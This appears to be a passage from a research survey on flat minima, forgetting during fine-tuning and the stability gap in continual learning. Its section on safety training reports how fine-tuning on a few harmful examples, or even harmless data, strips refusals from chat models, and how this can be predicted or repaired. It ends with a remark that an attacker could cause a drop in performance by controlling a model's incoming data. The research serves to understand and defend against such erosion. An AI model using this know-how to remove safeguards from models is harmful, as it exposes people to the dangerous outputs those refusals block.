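F2M comes closest to the missing control because it trains toward a flat minimum only in the first stage, and clamping then limits each parameter's movement by the same amount whether or not the minimum is flat. Its 2.1-point gain under clamping is therefore the best available estimate of what flatness adds when movement is limited, although the adjusted class averages account for part of that gain.

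## Flatness of pretrained language models and what survives fine-tuning

The developer of a pretrained language model usually cannot know what the model will learn next. Others may fine-tune it on code, medical questions or a new language, and most use an ordinary optimiser with no penalty or projection. The developer can still influence where pretraining ends, and so how steeply the pretraining loss rises around the released parameters. Because pretraining and fine-tuning are separate, researchers can also make the controlled comparison that the image experiments lacked.

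### Catastrophic overtraining

More pretraining normally improves a base model, but it can make the fine-tuned model worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the later copies were better. Afterwards, the copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the copy that had seen 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions, and was roughly level with a copy that had half as much pretraining.

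The decline seen in OLMo-1B did not appear in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, it would not begin in a 7-billion-parameter model until about 17 trillion tokens.

The saved copies also differed in their learning rate, which fell throughout the run. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity on web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also raised perplexity more in models that had trained longer. Early in pretraining, the base model improved faster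 than its fragility grew. Later, its fragility grew faster than it improved, so perplexity after fine-tuning first fell and then rose as pretraining got longer.

A lower learning rate during fine-tuning limits the damage, but the model may learn the new task less well. Even when Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for the new task, longer pretraining eventually worsened web-text perplexity on four of six datasets.

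They also analyse a linear network that multiplies two $d\times d$ matrices. It learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the pretraining loss by $\sigma^2$, but the larger weights also amplify any noise. With noise of standard deviation $\gamma$ on every weight, the expected loss changes by

$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma)\,\sigma.$$

With $d=100$ and $\gamma=0.05$, $2d\gamma^2=0.5$. A feature of strength 0.8 then lowers the noisy loss by 0.24. A feature of strength 0.2 lowers the clean loss by 0.04 but raises the noisy loss by 0.06. In this model, long pretraining is harmful because it keeps adding weak features that raise the noisy loss.

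### The edge of stability

The learning rate limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than the last.

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian tends to rise during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then hovers there. This is called the edge of stability. Training does not diverge, because the steps that overshoot move the parameters to places where the curvature is lower. A high learning rate therefore sets a low limit on the curvature, and reducing the rate at the end of training raises that limit.

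Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive the corresponding ceiling for Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step:

$$\left(\frac{2}{\eta}-\gamma\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the decay, and $\beta_1$ sets how long past gradients influence Adam's updates. The ceiling applies to the curvature after Adam rescales each parameter. With the common value $\beta_1=0.9$, the ceiling is 19 times as high as for plain gradient descent.

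Computing eigenvalues takes a lot of computation for large models, so Kalra and colleagues instead measure the critical sharpness, which is 2 divided by the lowest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. Measuring it takes five or six evaluations of the loss. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the critical sharpness dropped early in pretraining and then climbed for the rest of the run as the learning rate fell. Some of the fragility of OLMo-1B's later copies could therefore come from their lower learning rates, though the results for the small models show that this is not the only cause.

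### Three ways to a flatter base model

If curvature causes the fragility, pretraining toward a flatter minimum should reduce it. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, by Ishaan Watts and colleagues, tests this with more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. The models had 20, 60 or 150 million parameters and were pretrained on 4 to 192 billion tokens. The interventions were a higher peak learning rate, a shorter annealing period (the end of training, when the learning rate falls), and SAM, which computes each gradient a short step uphill.

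A base model can seem to resist forgetting because it has learned little during fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each base model at many learning rates, using the ordinary optimiser AdamW, and compared forgetting at the same loss on the new data. They measured forgetting as the rise in pretraining loss.

The clearest result came from a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on code. Fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM, an 80% smaller increase. With SAM, perplexity rose by 11% instead of 65%. SAM also reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics, music and instruction data. It helped least with instructions, probably because they most resembled the pretraining text. Its advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens.

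The settings that gave the best base model were not the ones that preserved most after fine-tuning:

| Setting (60 million parameters, 192 billion tokens) | Lowest pretraining loss | Best trade-off after fine-tuning on code |
|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.003, the highest tried |
| Share of training spent annealing | 20% | 5%, the shortest tried |

Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss before fine-tuning and found that those trained with SAM forgot less. The comparison tested whether SAM helped only by slowing training, which would leave the model at an earlier and less fragile stage. On code, music and one of the mathematics datasets, ordinary models became more fragile as their pretraining loss approached 3.43, while the SAM models kept improving.

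Using SAM's extra compute to train with AdamW on more tokens would probably not have closed the gap, since AdamW's models grew more fragile with more training. The learning rate may explain part of this increase in fragility, because Watts and colleagues lowered the peak rate from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion. This does not affect the comparison with SAM, which used the same rates.

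Annealing has similar effects in larger models. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters without the final learning rate decay. These models ended in flatter minima and did better after fine-tuning, even where the usual schedule gave a better base model. But models can do better after fine-tuning by learning more as well as by forgetting less.

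### SAM in a billion-parameter model

Since annealing seemed to be the critical phase, Watts and colleagues tried using SAM only in that phase. In the 60-million-parameter model, this kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the training compute. They then took OLMo-2-1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained two copies on another 50 billion, one with AdamW and the other with SAM. This stage, called mid-training, uses a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of data than earlier training.

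SAM made the base model slightly worse, with an average of 42.9 on ten benchmarks compared with 43.2 for AdamW. When both models were fine-tuned to the same loss on new data, SAM reduced the drop in this average by 31% after fine-tuning on MetaMath, 22% on StackMathQA (both sets of mathematics problems) and 35% on Tülu-3 (instructions). Watts and colleagues measured both models' drops from 43.2, which slightly favours AdamW. One passage of their paper describes gains on all four fine-tuning datasets, but the conclusion reports none on the fourth, MusicPile, even though music had shown some of the largest gains in the small models.

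They also tested quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. It moves the weights without teaching the model anything, so any loss of ability is pure damage:

| Mid-training | Average, before | Average, 4-bit | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 43.2 | 38.9 | 44.0 | 21.6 |
| SAM | 42.9 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |

SAM reduced the damage by 40%, measured from 43.2. About four fifths of its advantage comes from GSM8K's mathematics problems. On the other nine benchmarks, it reduced the damage by about 17%.

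### Does curvature explain the gains?

The argument for flat base models depends on the second-order formula. Watts and colleagues compared its predictions with the actual pretraining loss of 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code.

The formula usually overestimated the loss, so the pretraining loss must rise less steeply far from the base model than its initial curvature suggests. In an earlier example, the curvature increased with distance and the estimate was too low. The formula was close after short pretraining and at low fine-tuning learning rates, and it became less accurate as the pretraining length or fine-tuning learning rate increased. It was also more accurate for models trained with SAM or a high peak learning rate.

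Watts and colleagues treat the formula as a rough upper bound on forgetting. But lowering a loose bound does not necessarily reduce forgetting, and the bound was loosest after long pretraining, when SAM's advantage was greatest.

Their direct measurements of curvature are more persuasive. Curvature along the fine-tuning displacement increased with pretraining, but more slowly with SAM, and it fell steadily as the peak learning rate rose. Watts and colleagues conclude that flatter minima, rather than shorter displacements, explain the reduced forgetting. However, directional curvature does not depend on the displacement's length, so it cannot rule out a difference in distance on its own.

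A flatter base model can also be combined with other methods of preventing forgetting. Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation gave a better trade-off when the base model was trained with SAM than when it was trained with AdamW.

### How much old data keeps the pretraining loss low

When the pretraining data are available, the person fine-tuning the model can mix some back in. Kalra and colleagues tried to predict how much is needed. They computed an update $\Delta$ from a mixture of web text and mathematics, and looked for the lowest learning rate at which a step along it would raise the loss on another task. To second order, that rate is

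$$\eta_c=\frac{2\,\Delta^\top g_1}{\Delta^\top H\Delta},$$

where $g_1$ and $H$ are the gradient and Hessian of the other task's loss and the step is $-\eta\Delta$. If the update conflicts with the other task's gradient, the top of the fraction is negative and every step does harm. The measure therefore combines curvature with the agreement between gradients.

In OLMo-2 7B, a small update computed mainly from mathematics was enough to raise the loss on web text. With about 70% web text, the losses on the different tasks began to rise at roughly the same update size, and this mix allowed the highest learning rate that harmed none of them.

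Kalra and colleagues then trained the model on a billion tokens with various mixtures and learning rates. GSM8K scores improved most with little web text and a high learning rate, beyond the predicted limit, while MMLU scores held up best within it. The best compromise used 60% web text, close to the predicted 70%, so more than half of the new training was on old data. The result is useful given that the measurement covers only the next training step, but it comes from a single model.

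### Basins of ability

Other researchers measure how far the weights can move before a model loses an ability. They call the region where the model keeps the ability a basin. A basin is defined like a low-loss region, but with a threshold on a test score instead of the loss.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of chat models and repeated several tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores for safety, mathematics and general knowledge did not change at all until the noise on each weight exceeded a standard deviation of about 0.001. Coding was already drifting down before it collapsed:

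| Noise per weight | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

The basin has a flat floor when models are scored on whether their answers are right, because an answer can stay right while the model becomes less sure of it. When Chen and colleagues measured likelihood instead, the surface was smooth with no basin. They argue that this threshold effect is not the full explanation, because the noisy models often worded their answers differently and still reached the right result.

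Larger models had wider basins. The basin of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion model, and the 0.5-billion model had almost no basin. Easier tasks also tended to have wider basins. Training mattered too, since the safety basin was as wide as the general-knowledge basin in Llama and Qwen but much narrower in Mistral.

Chen and colleagues also found that the basin widened during pretraining, which seems to contradict the results on overtraining. The findings may describe different stages of pretraining. Their model had 127 million parameters and was trained on roughly 160 tokens per parameter, which is about where the experiments by Springer, Goyal and colleagues begin.

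Adding noise to the weights during pretraining can also widen the basin. When Chen and colleagues did this before computing each gradient, the same small model lost less ability during fine-tuning than versions pretrained with AdamW, SAM or dropout.

### Random noise and real fine-tuning

Most random directions in weight space are harmless, but even a short move along the worst direction Chen and colleagues found destroyed every ability they tested. Fine-tuning directions range between these extremes. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version was about as safe as random noise. The direction produced by fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions, had a narrower basin. Only ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples produced a direction that was very damaging to safety but not to mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

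Chen and colleagues nevertheless propose that benign fine-tuning does no more damage than random noise, because fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. Their own result for Alpaca counts against this, as do the results for the image networks described earlier, where updates for a new task did about a thousand times as much damage as random updates of the same length.

They also prove a guarantee that covers every direction. Suppose a model keeps an average score $p$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. After a displacement of length $\|\Delta\|$, its average score under the same noise is at least

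$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B, the measured safety score is at least 0.9 with $\sigma=0.003$. The guarantee then falls to 0.5 at a displacement of only 0.004. The first step of Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.00001 it moves 7 billion weights a total distance of about 0.8. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the guaranteed region on its first step.

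Even where the loss is flat, nearby parameter settings can also differ in which tasks they do well. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested thousands of random perturbations of Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Random changes improved the score on a given task more often in larger models. But the changes that helped one task most tended to hurt others, and this specialisation also increased with model size.

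Combining the answers of the best 50 perturbed models was about as accurate as standard reinforcement learning with the same training compute. Some of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

### Safety training and harmless data

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can undo this. Chen and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning a chat model for one pass through the Alpaca dataset raised its rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten deliberately harmful examples raised its rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

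*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduced the term "safety basin" for the region in which a model's refusals survive random changes to its weights. Safety dropped abruptly outside this region. *AsFT* (2025) found that the basin is much wider in some directions than in others. The weights could move far along the direction in which safety training had shifted them and stay in the basin, but much less far along a perpendicular direction obtained from harmful data.

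*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026; a different Springer) explains why harmless fine-tuning can turn towards the few dangerous directions in a space with billions of dimensions, even if its first step avoids them. Suppose safety depends on one sharp direction $s$, with loss $50s^2$, and the fine-tuning loss is $-x+0.1xs$. At (0, 0) the gradient points along $x$, so the first step leaves $s$ unchanged. But as $x$ grows, the $0.1xs$ term pushes $s$ away from zero. After a short training time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $-0.05t^2$, so the safety loss is about $0.125t^4$. Doubling the training time multiplies this loss by 16, which would look like a sudden failure.

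The general proof gives the same fourth-power growth early in training, provided the fine-tuning loss links the two kinds of direction in this way. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* assumes that it does in real models, and the measurement needed to check this takes too much compute for large ones. The paper also concludes that projection methods offer false reassurance, but the proof does not establish this because it covers only unrestricted training. In the example, removing $s$ from every step by projection would prevent the damage completely, and constrained editing methods do project every step. Such a projection fails only if the sharp directions rotate during training, and this rotation enters the proof only as a minor correction.

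Springer, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on seven datasets. Every dataset made the models more harmful, including conversation summaries and 100 random mathematics problems, but some did far more damage than others. To predict the damage, they calculated $\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the weights and $F$ is a compressed Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers. With full fine-tuning, this score separated most of the more damaging datasets from the less damaging ones. It failed for LoRA, and for 100 Alpaca examples chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Calculating the score requires the fine-tuned weights, so it can replace a safety test but not the fine-tuning run.

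Filtering the fine-tuning data may not do much to preserve safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that safety weakened to a similar degree whether the training examples had the highest gradient scores, had the lowest or were chosen at random, whereas earlier researchers blamed a few harmless examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Fine-tuning raised the curvature in the later layers, but the internal features that represent safety survived. The paper's explanation is that the model still represents what makes a request dangerous, but its last layers no longer turn this into a refusal.

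If so, repairing safety should be easier than training it again. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) likewise finds that the shape of the loss on harmful content is largely intact after fine-tuning. Its method uses curvature to raise that loss selectively while preserving performance on the new task. In Qwen2.5-7B, the method cut the attack success rate to nearly zero and left a wider safety basin than the other methods tested. It adjusts only LoRA parameters, and it may work less well where the new task conflicts with safety, as in creative writing.

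## Why optimisers leave the shared region when a new task starts

Mirzadeh and colleagues found straight paths of low loss from an old task's solution to a joint solution, but ordinary training does not usually follow them. Even a network that ends up good at both tasks may have done badly on the old one during training.

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every training step instead of only at the end of each task. In networks trained with replay, accuracy on the old tasks fell sharply just after each switch to a new task, then partly recovered. This temporary drop, called the stability gap, also appeared with the EWC penalty and with a method that penalises changes in the network's outputs. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites a similar drop in the continued pretraining of large language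 models.

De Lange and colleagues measure the worst case with the average minimum accuracy. For each old task, they take the lowest accuracy at any step after the network has learned that task, and they average these values. On 20 tasks of Split miniImageNet, the final accuracy over all tasks was 32.9%, but the average minimum was 0.5%, so accuracy on almost every old task had fallen close to zero at some point.

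### The drop with all the old data

Accuracy on old tasks can drop during training on a new one even when replay uses all the old data. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023), a network trained this way on three tasks of Rotated MNIST finished with an average accuracy of 97.5%, but its average minimum accuracy on the old tasks was 86.7%. Replay with a small store only approximates the old loss, but here training was already minimising the right loss, so a poor approximation cannot explain the drop and a better loss function cannot remove it.

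Hess and colleagues argue that a better route should exist, because Mirzadeh and colleagues found low-loss lines. In *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap*, Kamath, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues (2024) examined such a line directly. Their second task only added images from the same distribution as the first, and the network kept access to all the old ones, but accuracy still dropped. The loss stayed low along the straight line between the start and end of SGD's path, but SGD did not follow that line.

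*Chunking* (2023) also found sudden drops when new data came from the same distribution as the old, so a gap can appear even when the tasks do not conflict.

These results suggest that the drop is avoidable, but not how to avoid it. Kamath and colleagues could draw the line only after SGD had reached its far end. An optimiser still at the old solution cannot follow that line because its endpoint has not yet been found.

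### One step on two quadratic losses

At the old solution, the gradient of the old loss is close to zero, even if the loss curves steeply around it. The gradient of the new loss is large because the network has not learned the new task. The first step on the joint loss is therefore almost the same as a step on the new task alone. De Lange and colleagues confirmed this for replay on Split MNIST, where the gradient from the stored examples was small just after a switch and grew once the parameters had moved.

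Two quadratic losses show what follows:

$$L_1=50u^2,\qquad L_2=\tfrac12(u+v-10)^2.$$

The old loss $L_1$ is steep along $u$ and flat along $v$. The new loss $L_2$ is shallow, but its minimum is far away. At (0, 10) both losses are zero, and moving there from (0, 0) along the $v$ axis keeps the old loss at zero all the way. Gradient descent on $L_1+L_2$ with a learning rate of 0.01 takes a different route:

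| Step | $u$ | $v$ | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.198 | 0.48 | 47.1 |
| 100 | 0.037 | 6.30 | 0.07 | 6.7 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 9.93 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

At the start, the gradients are (0, 0) for the old loss and (−10, −10) for the new one, so both parameters move by 0.1 although only $v$ needs to. The old loss affects the direction of the updates only after it has risen, and then takes hundreds of steps to recover. A much lower learning rate spreads the rise over more steps, but the old loss still peaks at about 0.45.

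EWC has the same weakness, because the gradient of its penalty is also zero at the old solution. With the full Hessian and $\lambda=1$, training in this example would take the same path.

The gap does not always appear. In the experiments by Hess and colleagues, networks that made only one pass through each natural-image task showed no clear gap. This may be because training on the old tasks had not converged, so their gradients had not vanished, but these runs used a learning rate ten times lower, which could also explain the result.

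### Projecting the joint gradient

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato introduced in 2017, uses stored examples to check each step. Let $g$ be the proposed gradient and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient on the stored examples. If $g^\top g_{\text{old}}$ is negative, a small step along $-g$ would raise the old loss. The cheaper version, A-GEM, then replaces $g$ with

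$$\bar g=g-\frac{g^\top g_{\text{old}}}{g_{\text{old}}^\top g_{\text{old}}}\,g_{\text{old}}.$$

A-GEM uses one average gradient for all the old tasks, whereas GEM checks each old task separately.

Both methods normally take $g$ from the new task alone. De Lange and colleagues found that GEM had a much larger stability gap than replay. In the two-loss example, $g_{\text{old}}$ is zero at the start, so GEM allows the harmful first step. It then blocks further movement along $u$ but does not undo the first step, so $u$ stays at 0.1 and the old loss at 0.5.

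Hess and colleagues therefore applied the projection to the gradient of the joint loss, which also pulls the parameters back. They registered their hypotheses and methods before running the experiments. These are the results with all the old data and several passes per task:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | No projection | A-GEM | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Minimum | 86.7% | 86.6% | 87.5% |
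| | Final | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100, same 20 classes in every task | Minimum | 42.9% | 42.7% | 42.2% |
| | Final | 52.4% | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | Minimum | 22.5% | 23.1% | 2.8% |
| | Final | 32.2% | 32.5% | 16.5% |
| Split miniImageNet | Minimum | 16.5% | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| | Final | 28.1% | 28.5% | 3.3% |

A-GEM made no significant difference. GEM helped slightly on Rotated MNIST but ruined training on two of the other benchmarks. With a small replay store, GEM raised final accuracy on Rotated MNIST from 91.9% to 93.7% but lowered accuracy on all three natural-image benchmarks. It also took about four times as long as replay.

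The example may explain why A-GEM did so little. After the first step, the joint gradient already has a non-negative dot product with the old-task gradient, so A-GEM never changes it. Orthogonal projection methods would do better because they store the steep directions in advance and would block movement along $u$ from the first step.

### Momentum

Most optimisers used in practice have momentum, so each step also follows earlier gradients. With a momentum of 0.9 in the two-loss example, the second step moves $u$ further, to 0.188, although the current gradient alone would move it slightly back. The old loss peaks at 1.77, compared with 0.5 without momentum.

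Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, found that momentum often enlarges the gap in real networks too. They also tested a remedy that imitates how the brain becomes more responsive under uncertainty. Their method multiplies the weights into a unit by a "gain", which rises when the network's predictions are uncertain, as they are after a switch, and then decays. The table gives the average size of the drop, relative to the accuracy before each switch, when training keeps all the old data:

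| Benchmark | SGD with momentum | Adam | Plain SGD | Gain modulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 26.7% | 28.3% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 42.5% | 31.0% | 24.1% | 13.4% |
| Split miniImageNet | 40.9% | 38.4% | 33.2% | 30.0% |
| Rotated MNIST | 11.7% | 9.2% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-100, same 20 classes in every task | 23.2% | 25.6% | 24.3% | 22.4% |

Gain modulation had the smallest gap on four benchmarks, though on the last one the differences were well within the variation between runs. Plain SGD achieved most or all of the reduction in the gap on Split MNIST and Rotated MNIST. Gain modulation's clearest improvement over plain SGD was on Split CIFAR-10.

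A higher gain enlarges the steps, but the larger steps alone do not explain the benefit. When Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues instead raised the learning rate by a matching amount, the gap on Split MNIST was larger. The smaller gaps did not lead to the better final performance that Hess and colleagues had hoped for, and Adam had slightly higher final accuracy on three of the five benchmarks.

Resetting the momentum at each task switch often reduced the gap, but not as much as gain modulation did. In the two-loss example, a reset would change nothing because the momentum already starts at zero. The harmful push comes from new-task gradients that accumulate after the switch.

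Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, found a similar pattern in small language models. The models learned to classify the sentiment of sentences and then the topics of news stories, with Adam and without replay. Adam's momentum is a running average,

$$m_t=0.9\,m_{t-1}+0.1\,b_t,$$

where $b_t$ is the newest gradient. Ruscio and colleagues split each update into a part from $b_t$ and a part from the stored average $m_{t-1}$, and estimated how each changed the old task's loss.

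They also separated two kinds of forgetting. A model can confuse the old answers with one another, or it can shift probability to words outside that set, which they call leakage. Leakage increased in all 18 runs, while confusion decreased in 16. In three runs, a Pythia model never ranked the correct old answer first among all words, but still ranked it above the other old answer 63 to 81% of the time.

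In all 13 runs that Ruscio and colleagues analysed step by step, the stored gradients increased leakage on balance and the current gradient reduced it. The harmful contributions came mainly from new-task gradients at least five updates old, and momentum left over from the old task had little effect.

Resetting momentum partway through the new task lowered the loss on the old task 32 updates later in all six Adam runs, by an average of 0.127 for Pythia. But a reset also changes how much of the new task the model learns. When Pythia copies with and without a reset performed equally well on the new task, the old-task loss was only 0.026 lower with a reset at one level of new-task performance, and 0.004 higher at another. Momentum therefore affects forgetting, but the evidence for resetting it as a remedy is weak. All the tasks had one-word answers, so the results may differ when models write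 longer text.

### Flat minima and smaller steps in steep directions

If the old solution is flat, the same first step should do less damage. Sycheva (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Optimization for Stability Gap Reduction*, a bachelor's thesis, tested this on Rotated MNIST with C-Flat, which extends SAM, and with an older method that averages the loss over nearby parameter settings. These are the drops in accuracy after the first switch, in percentage points:

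| Base optimiser | Unmodified | C-Flat | Averaging over nearby settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 6.3 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Adam | 15.8 | 12.2 | 23.3 |

Final accuracies changed by at most 1.3 points. C-Flat reduced the drop with both optimisers, but it ran before and after the task switch, so the benefit may come from its steps on the new task rather than from a flatter solution to the old task.

*Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* reports a method that greatly reduces the gap in large pretrained networks. Sycheva lists low-rank adapters and freezing the output layer among the remedies others have tried, and warns that such restrictions can make new tasks harder to learn.

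Aguilar, Herbozo Contreras and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Loss Landscape Navigation*, shorten the steps in steep directions. Their method, Trajectory-Modulated Landscape Navigation (TMLN), trains on new and stored examples together and divides the gradient by an importance value for each parameter:

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i-\eta\,\frac{\nabla_i L}{F_i+\lambda+\gamma S_i}.$$

$F_i$ is the diagonal Fisher value from the stored examples. $S_i$ is high if moving the parameter did a lot to lower the loss on earlier tasks. $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are constants.

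Unlike a penalty, this division has an effect even while the old gradient is zero. In the two-loss example, with $F$ equal to the old curvature, $\lambda=1$ and no $S$ term, the first step goes to (0.001, 0.1) instead of (0.1, 0.1). The old loss later peaks at about 0.07 instead of 0.5.

On Split CIFAR-100 without task labels, TMLN reached a final accuracy of 17.6%, compared with 9.2% for ordinary replay and 12.1% for the next best method. On CORe50, a set of object images, its lead over replay was only 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs.

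TMLN did not keep the network in the old task's low-loss valley, although Aguilar and colleagues describe the path as staying there. While the network learned the second task of Split CIFAR-100 with TMLN, its loss on the first rose from 1.14 to 9.07, about twice the 4.6 that uniform guessing among 100 classes would give. The loss rose further with replay, to 22.5, so TMLN limited the damage. Aguilar and colleagues report accuracy only after whole tasks, so their results do not show whether TMLN reduces the temporary drop in accuracy.

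### Where replay ends up

In *Rehearsal revealed*, Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) studied where the parameters end up under replay once training has recovered. They stored 50 to 100 examples per task from Split MNIST, Split CIFAR-10 and Split miniImageNet. The parameters first moved towards the new task's own solution, then turned along the edge of the region where the stored examples had low loss.

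The loss on the first task rose steadily along the straight line from the solution after that task to the solution after five tasks, with no ridge in between. Verwimp and colleagues conclude that replay keeps the network in the same low-loss region, or on its edge, though a steady rise can still mean substantial forgetting.

A small store of old examples is also least reliable at the edge of the region. On miniImageNet, the final network had almost no loss on the stored examples but a much higher loss on the rest of the old task's data. It had overfitted the stored examples, so their loss did not show that training had gone too far.

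To move away from the edge, Verwimp and colleagues finished each task with up to 20 extra updates on the stored examples alone. Final accuracy after five tasks changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Examples stored in total | Replay | With extra updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 100 | 72.9% | 82.3% |
| Split MNIST | 1,000 | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 100 | 46.7% | 47.4% |
| Split miniImageNet | 100 | 25.7% | 29.8% |

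The extra updates helped most on MNIST with the smaller store, where overfitting should be worst. On CIFAR-10, the gain was no larger than the variation between runs.

### Measuring only at the end of a task

Most comparisons of methods for preventing forgetting use accuracy at the end of each task, which reveals little about the path the optimiser took during training. When De Lange and colleagues increased the rotation between MNIST tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, the final accuracy of replay fell by 6.6 points, but its average minimum accuracy fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%. Two methods with similar final accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose during training.

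Infrequent tests can also miss the lowest point in accuracy. On Split miniImageNet, the average minimum accuracy was 0.5% when testing after every step and 3.6% when testing after every thousand steps. De Lange and colleagues reduced the computation needed for frequent testing by using only 1,000 examples per task.

The gap matters more when a system answers queries while it learns, because users can then encounter the drop in performance. If a developer keeps the old version in service until training ends, users never see it, and the main drawback is the computation spent on relearning. De Lange and colleagues also warn that an attacker who controls the incoming data could cause a drop deliberately by changing the data abruptly.
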